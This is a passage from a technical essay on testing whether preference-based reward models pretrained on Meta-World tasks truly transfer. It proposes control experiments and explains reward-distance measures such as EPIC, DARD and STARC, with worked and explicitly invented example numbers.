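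An average above 50% doesn't show which tasks the policy can do. If it always succeeded on ML10's three closely matched tasks and always failed on the shelf and lever tasks, it would score 60%. ML45's held-out tasks have fewer close matches, so its result is harder to explain this way and is better evidence that a policy can learn something more general. But the policy receives the true reward throughout, and a reward model that learns from a few comparisons might not do as well on the same tasks.

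Najar and colleagues also looked at the internal vectors METTA uses to represent ML10's tasks. The test tasks lay near related training tasks, which they interpret as a sign of generalisation beyond memorisation. This supports the idea that the policy relies on similarity between tasks, but it doesn't show what makes the tasks similar. The vectors for opening and closing a drawer could be close together because both tasks involve moving an object along a track, or just because their observations contain similar numbers.

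### Similarity as a premise

Supporters of few-shot adaptation can reasonably defend test tasks that critics consider too similar to the training tasks, because meta-learning is meant to give an advantage only on tasks from the same distribution. Hejna and Sadigh define the problem this way, with the earlier tasks and the new one all drawn from a distribution $p(\mathcal T)$. MAML optimises adaptation only on the training tasks, so there is no reason to expect it to prepare the model for unrelated ones.

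Similar tasks are also common in practice. A household robot will encounter many doors and drawers, and a factory may regularly add new versions of the same packing task. If training a robot to open doors lets a person answer far fewer questions about closing them, the method is useful even if it doesn't help the robot learn a less similar task, such as hanging up mugs.

It is hard to say what distribution a short list of hand-picked tasks represents. With parametric variation, the evaluator can define a range of goals or speeds and draw test values from it at random. Meta-World has no such rule for generating kinds of task, so whether Door Unlock comes from the same distribution as the ten training tasks is a matter of judgement.

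The benchmark's aims are also broader than this premise. McLean and colleagues describe ML10 and ML45 as tests of whether a method can learn general skills and combine them in new ways on unseen tasks. They define separate distributions for training and test tasks. A good result on closely related tasks satisfies Hejna and Sadigh's definition of the problem, but it only partly demonstrates the abilities that the benchmark was designed to test.

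The disagreement is therefore mostly about how broadly to state the result. The six Meta-World tests support the claim that pretraining on ten kinds of tabletop task can greatly reduce the number of simulated answers needed for a new task, at least when most of the new tasks closely match an earlier one. They are much weaker evidence that a robot with ten learned tasks could learn whatever its owner asks for next with a twentieth of the answers. Only Door Unlock offers much evidence for this broader claim, and even there the robot arm was the same and the oracle teacher's reward function came from the same benchmark.

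## Designing a test that separates transfer from resemblance

The comparison with PEBBLE shows that pretraining reduced the number of answers needed, but it doesn't show which learned information caused the reduction. An evaluator can investigate this with additional tests, most of which remove one possible source of help. Hejna and Sadigh's Meta-World comparison included none of these tests. The easiest to run come first.

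| Order | What the evaluator runs | What a good result would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The pretrained reward model with no new answers | The model already covered the task |
| 2 | The nearest training task's reward, unchanged | An old reward is good enough |
| 3 | A model pretrained on shuffled labels | The gain doesn't come from what the labels taught |
| 4 | A model pretrained without related tasks | General familiarity with the robot is enough |
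| 5 | Pretraining with whole families of task held out | The gain doesn't depend on close relatives |
| 6 | Test tasks at graded distances | The gain extends to distant tasks |
| 7 | Training sets of different sizes | More kinds of task help with distant ones |

### Controls without new pretraining

In the zero-query control, a policy trains on the pretrained reward model for as long as it would in the full test, but the teacher answers no queries. If the policy reaches the target success rate, the task needed no adaptation.

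Failure is harder to interpret because MAML's weights need not suit any task before adaptation, so the evaluator should also try a model fitted to all the pretraining comparisons at once. That model can still fail on a familiar object if the new task reverses the goal, such as opening a drawer instead of closing it.

In the nearest-reward control, the evaluator trains a SAC policy in the test environment using the hand-written reward from the most similar training task instead of a learned reward model. For Sweep Into, that would be the reward for Sweep. If the puck still ends up in the hole often enough, a method can succeed on this task without learning a new reward.

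A few answers might also be enough to pick the right reward from a list. Hejna and Sadigh's pretraining covered 250 reward functions, and eight error-free answers to ideal questions can distinguish 256. A stricter version of the control selects whichever of the 250 agrees most often with the teacher's answers, then trains a policy on it. If the adapted reward model does no better with the same number of answers, there is no evidence that it learned more than which pretraining reward to use.

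### Shuffled labels

For the shuffled-label control, the evaluator keeps the pretraining segments but assigns the preferences at random. The model still receives realistic inputs and the same number of updates, but the labels contain no information about any task. Any saving that remains must come from the inputs or the training procedure.

Random labels can make this control too weak. The best a model can do is give every segment a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69, and MAML may learn to disregard new answers. The evaluator can avoid this by inventing a reward for each training task, such as a random weighting of the observation's entries, and labelling the segments with it. The labels are then consistent within a task, so the model can learn to adapt quickly without learning anything true about doors or drawers.

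Muslimani and Taylor (2025) ran a related check in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, Sub-optimal Data Pre-training (SDP), pretrains a reward model to give a low reward to poor behaviour. When they replaced the recorded states and actions in this step with random numbers, final performance on two locomotion tasks was significantly worse. The benefit of pretraining therefore depended on realistic inputs, even though every label was the same.

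### Pretraining without related tasks

SDP also pretrains without related tasks. It takes 50,000 time steps of random behaviour in the test environment and labels each with the lowest possible reward, usually zero. After the reward model trains on these labels, the robot practises briefly so that the first questions show new behaviour. Ordinary learning from comparisons follows. The table gives final success rates with an oracle teacher, averaged over five seeds.

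| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with SDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | 7,500 | 10% | 66% |
| Door Unlock | 500 | 42% | 80% |
| Door Lock | 500 | 38% | 80% |
| Drawer Open | 1,000 | 4% | 36% |
| Window Open | 200 | 34% | 54% |

The budgets for Door Unlock and Drawer Open are the same as Hejna and Sadigh's. Door Unlock was their best evidence that pretraining helps on a task without a close match, yet SDP reached 80% on it without data from any other task. When Muslimani and Taylor added SDP to SURF instead of PEBBLE, the combination reached 80% on both tasks. General familiarity with the robot might therefore explain part of Hejna and Sadigh's saving.

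Across nine tasks and four base methods, SDP's reported results show a significant improvement in 23 of 36 experiments and no significant harm. One of the 23 looks doubtful. On Door Unlock, a method called RUNE rose from 26% to 36%, but the 95% intervals of ±23 and ±39 points don't fit the reported p-value of 0.02. SDP also beat PEBBLE in a study with 16 people, who answered 40 or 48 comparisons on pole-balancing tasks.

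Another experiment used Drawer Open data for pretraining and Door Open for testing. The data came from a partly trained policy that opened the drawer about 14% of the time, and every step again received the lowest reward. This worked about as well as using data from Door Open itself. Data from a related task can therefore help even when its reward labels contain no information about that task's goal.

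Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, also pretrain without task rewards. Their method, FB-PbRL, learns from recorded behaviour which states a robot will visit under many policies. It then uses comparisons on the new task to select a vector that describes one of those policies, and further training adjusts the networks around that vector.

With 2,000 comparisons, FB-PbRL averaged a score of 847 on four tasks for a four-legged robot, against 631 for OPRL, the best of the other preference-based methods. A variant that drew all comparisons from 10,000 recorded time steps averaged 826. Cutting its comparisons to 200 lowered performance by about 10%, to roughly 740, which is still above OPRL's score with 2,000. If the two variants are comparable, FB-PbRL needs at most a tenth as many comparisons as OPRL to match its score, without any labels from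 earlier tasks.

FB-PbRL's performance depends on what the recordings contain. When a point mass had to reach one of four corners, the method scored between 598 and 927 for three corners but only 6 for the fourth. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to uneven coverage in the recordings. In its one Meta-World test, which used human labels and involved pressing a button from above, FB-PbRL scored 71%, compared with 70% for an earlier method.

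If methods like these saved as many answers as pretraining on related tasks, the case for task transfer would be much weaker. The published numbers don't show whether they do, because the settings differ.

| | Few-shot adaptation | SDP | FB-PbRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | 1.5 million labelled comparisons from other tasks | Mostly random behaviour in the test environment | Reward-free recordings of the test robot in its environment |
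| Practice on the new task | Yes | Yes | No, recorded data only |
| Segment length on Meta-World tasks where reported | 25 steps | 50 steps | Not stated |
| Main comparison | Against a baseline with 20 times the budget | At equal budgets | At a fixed budget |

SDP and FB-PbRL also have an advantage over few-shot adaptation because their pretraining usually includes behaviour from the test environment. Baseline results vary between papers too. PEBBLE solved Door Unlock 42% of the time in Muslimani and Taylor's tests but learned no meaningful policy with the same number of comparisons in Hejna and Sadigh's. For a fair control, the evaluator should remove the task labels from the behaviour already recorded for the ten training tasks, pretrain SDP or FB-PbRL on it, and then use the same questions and practice schedule as for few-shot adaptation.

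### Holding out families and adding training tasks

A family hold-out removes only tasks closely related to the test task from pretraining, whereas pretraining without task labels removes everything a model could learn from earlier rewards. To test Door Unlock, for example, the evaluator excludes opening, closing and locking a door, and to test Drawer Open, closing a drawer. Each excluded task needs a replacement from outside the family to keep the number of training tasks and labels the same. Custom task sets make this easy to set up in Meta-World.

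Tasks can be grouped into families by object or by movement. A window slides much as a drawer does, so a model that has never trained on drawers may still have learned the movement from windows. Running the test twice is worthwhile, first excluding training tasks with the same object as the test task, then also excluding those with the same movement.

The evaluator should then vary the number of kinds of training task, for example between 5, 10, 20 and 40, while holding the total number of labels constant so that a larger set doesn't also mean more data. Larger random sets are also more likely to contain a relative of the test task. The chance of including a given counterpart is 23% with ten random training tasks and 68% with 30, so the evaluator should exclude relatives at every size. If the saving on distant tasks still rises with the number of kinds, the model is probably learning something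 general. If it rises only when relatives are included, resemblance is the better explanation.

### Measuring the distance between rewards

Grading the test tasks requires a measure of distance between rewards. Subtracting one reward from another isn't enough, because very different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. For example, the best policy stays the same when a reward is multiplied by a positive number. It also stays the same under potential shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ assigns each state a number and $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

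Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance that ignores both changes, called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). Its first stage, canonicalisation, cancels any shaping:

$$C(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,m(s')-m(s)-\gamma\,\bar m$$

Here $m(s)$ is the average reward for leaving state $s$, with the action and the next state drawn independently from chosen distributions. $\bar m$ is the average of $m$ over the same distribution of states. The last term is constant, so it can't affect a correlation, and *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching* (2022) notes that it can be omitted in practice.

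The second stage computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two canonical rewards over a set of transitions and converts it to the Pearson distance:

$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

Suppose a drawer is either shut or open, all four transitions are equally likely, and $\gamma$ is 0.5. The opening reward is 1 whenever the drawer is open at the end of a step, and the closing reward is 1 whenever it is shut. The shaped opening reward uses a potential of 2 for an open drawer and 0 for a shut one.

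| Transition | Opening | Opening, shaped | Canonical form of both | Closing | Canonical form of closing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut to shut | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Shut to open | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Open to shut | 0 | −2 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Open to open | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The calculation for the shaped reward on the second transition starts from 2. The average reward for leaving the open state is −1, which adds −0.5 after discounting. We then subtract the average reward for leaving the shut state, which is 1. The overall average is 0, so the result is $2-0.5-1-0=0.5$.

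Without canonicalisation, the two opening rewards would have a correlation of 0.71 and a distance of 0.38. Canonicalisation reduces that distance to 0. The opening and closing rewards have a correlation of −1 and a distance of 1.

For rewards that depend only on where a step ends, like the plain opening and closing rewards, canonicalisation simplifies to subtracting the average. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses this kind of simplification for tasks with a goal state.

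A small EPIC distance also limits how much reward a robot loses by following the best policy for the wrong reward. But the limit is loose, because with a discount of 0.99, Gleave and colleagues' formula multiplies the distance by 1,600 before applying other factors. EPIC is therefore more useful for ranking test tasks than for predicting success rates.

### What these distances can miss

EPIC measures how far two rewards favour the same behaviour, not how many answers a model needs to adapt from one to the other. The mirror-image drawer rewards described earlier share the gripper points and reverse the rest. If these two parts vary independently and by equal amounts, the rewards have a correlation of 0 and an EPIC distance of 0.71, the same as two unrelated rewards, although adapting between them is much easier than adapting between unrelated ones. A useful second measure is how much of the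 test reward's variation can be explained by a weighted sum of the canonical training rewards, with negative weights allowed.

The result also depends on the chosen states. Gleave and colleagues designed a reward called Mirage that matched the true reward in a maze except near one state, where it was higher than at the goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.017 with states from random behaviour, almost 0 with states from an expert, and 0.397 with a mixture of the two. Policies trained on Mirage performed very badly, and only the distance measured with the mixture was large enough to indicate this. For Meta-World, the evaluator should use a mixture of expert, misdirected and random behaviour and check whether the ranking of tasks changes with the proportions.

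Another problem is that EPIC can pair states that no single step could connect. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues found in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) that this made EPIC unreliable for learned rewards, which can give arbitrary values to impossible movements. On a simulated arm, EPIC placed a model trained on preferences slightly closer to the true reward (a distance of 0.165) than a model trained on numerical rewards (0.182). However, the policy trained on the preference model earned only 33, while the policy trained on the other model earned 82.

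Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), uses a model of the environment to choose next states that the robot could plausibly reach. It ranked the two models correctly, at 0.064 and 0.050. But Wulfe and colleagues warn that DARD is poorly suited to robots with short time steps and smooth rewards, because neighbouring transitions then have almost the same reward and noise dominates the comparison. Many Meta-World tasks probably have both properties. EPIC's problem is smaller on Meta-World, because the version 2 rewards are hand-written and score one state and action at a time.

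Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that also depend on how the environment responds to actions. One member canonicalises a reward by using the value function $V^\pi$, the future reward expected from each state under a fixed policy $\pi$:

$$C_\pi(s,a)=\bar R(s,a)+\gamma\,\bar V(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$$

Here $\bar R(s,a)$ is the average reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\bar V(s,a)$ is the average value of the next state, with each possible next state weighted by its probability in both averages. STARC distances give upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss for any pair of policies, whereas Gleave and colleagues' bound covers only the best policies. The wider coverage matters because training rarely finds the best policy.

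These guarantees are harder to compute. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that STARC's value functions require much more computation than the sampling used by EPIC and DARD. It also reports that EPIC performs poorly when the data covers few of the possible transitions.

None of these distances solves the problem of different objects sharing an observation slot. The evaluator can calculate a distance between a door reward and a puck reward on the same states, but the result may mean very little. EPIC, DARD and STARC also all compare two rewards within one set of states and actions, whereas the door and puck environments respond differently to the same action.

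One remedy is to rewrite both rewards in shared terms, such as the gripper's distance from the object and the object's distance from its goal. But this assumes that the door handle and the puck play the same role, which is part of what the evaluator is testing. EPIC is therefore most reliable for tasks that share an object. When the objects differ, the evaluator should report EPIC alongside a plain description of how the tasks differ in object, movement and number of stages.

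### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a reward model trains on ten kinds of task and the evaluator tests it on four others. All the numbers below are invented. The zero-query and nearest-reward columns show success rates. The last four columns show the reduction in queries needed to reach 80% success, compared with a model trained from scratch.

| Test task | Distance to nearest training reward | Zero queries | Nearest reward | Shuffled labels | No task labels | Family held out | Full pretraining |
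|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer to a new stop | 0.1 | 62% | 91% | 1 | 4 | 4 | 32 |
| Slide a lid | 0.3 | 20% | 25% | 1 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Turn a lock | 0.5 | 5% | 10% | 1 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| Hang a mug | 0.7 | 0% | 0% | 1 | 2 | 8 | 8 |

The full saving on each task splits into three factors:

$$S_{\text{full}}=S_{\text{no labels}}\times\frac{S_{\text{held out}}}{S_{\text{no labels}}}\times\frac{S_{\text{full}}}{S_{\text{held out}}}$$

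The first factor measures general familiarity with the robot. The second measures how much the rewards of less similar tasks help, and the third measures how much those of closely related tasks help.

| Test task | General familiarity | Less similar tasks | Close relatives | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer to a new stop | 4 | 1 | 8 | An old reward already solves the task |
| Slide a lid | 16 | 1 | 1 | Earlier task rewards add nothing |
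| Turn a lock | 2 | 1 | 8 | The extra saving depends on a close relative |
| Hang a mug | 2 | 4 | 1 | Knowledge carries over from less similar tasks |

Only the mug provides evidence of transfer, and it has the smallest full saving of the four. The average full saving of 18 therefore makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

Shuffled labels save nothing in this example. If they had saved a factor of 8 on the mug, the training procedure or the inputs could explain the whole result. If each budget is double the one before, the mug's factor of 4 could be anywhere from 2 to 8 even before allowing for chance differences between runs.

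### The cost in runs

A full version with four test tasks, ten seeds and seven budgets from 50 to 3,200 comparisons would take 2,360 policy runs. The evaluator can reduce this by starting with the middle budget and moving up or down depending on the result. Testing three budgets is then enough to find the smallest sufficient one, provided success doesn't fall as the number of comparisons grows.

| Part of the test | Calculation | Runs |
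|---|---|---|
| From scratch, full pretraining, shuffled labels, no task labels, family held out | 5 methods × 3 budgets × 10 seeds × 4 tasks | 600 |
| Zero queries, nearest reward, SAC on the true reward | 3 methods × 10 seeds × 4 tasks | 120 |
| Three other sizes of training set | 3 sizes × 3 budgets × 10 seeds × 4 tasks | 360 |
| Total | | 1,080 |

By comparison, Hejna and Sadigh's Meta-World experiments would total 180 runs if all six configurations had five seeds on all six tasks. Each control needs its own reward model pretraining, but policy training takes more compute. EPIC adds little to the total, since Gleave and colleagues computed a rough version for a simple task in 17 seconds.

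An evaluator who can run only two controls should keep the family hold-out and pretraining without task labels. Together they give all three factors in the example. The family hold-out shows whether the saving depends on closely related tasks, and pretraining without task labels shows whether earlier rewards were needed. The test then takes 520 runs, including the from-scratch baseline, full pretraining and the SAC reference. The nearest-reward control is the best one to add next and takes only 40 more runs.
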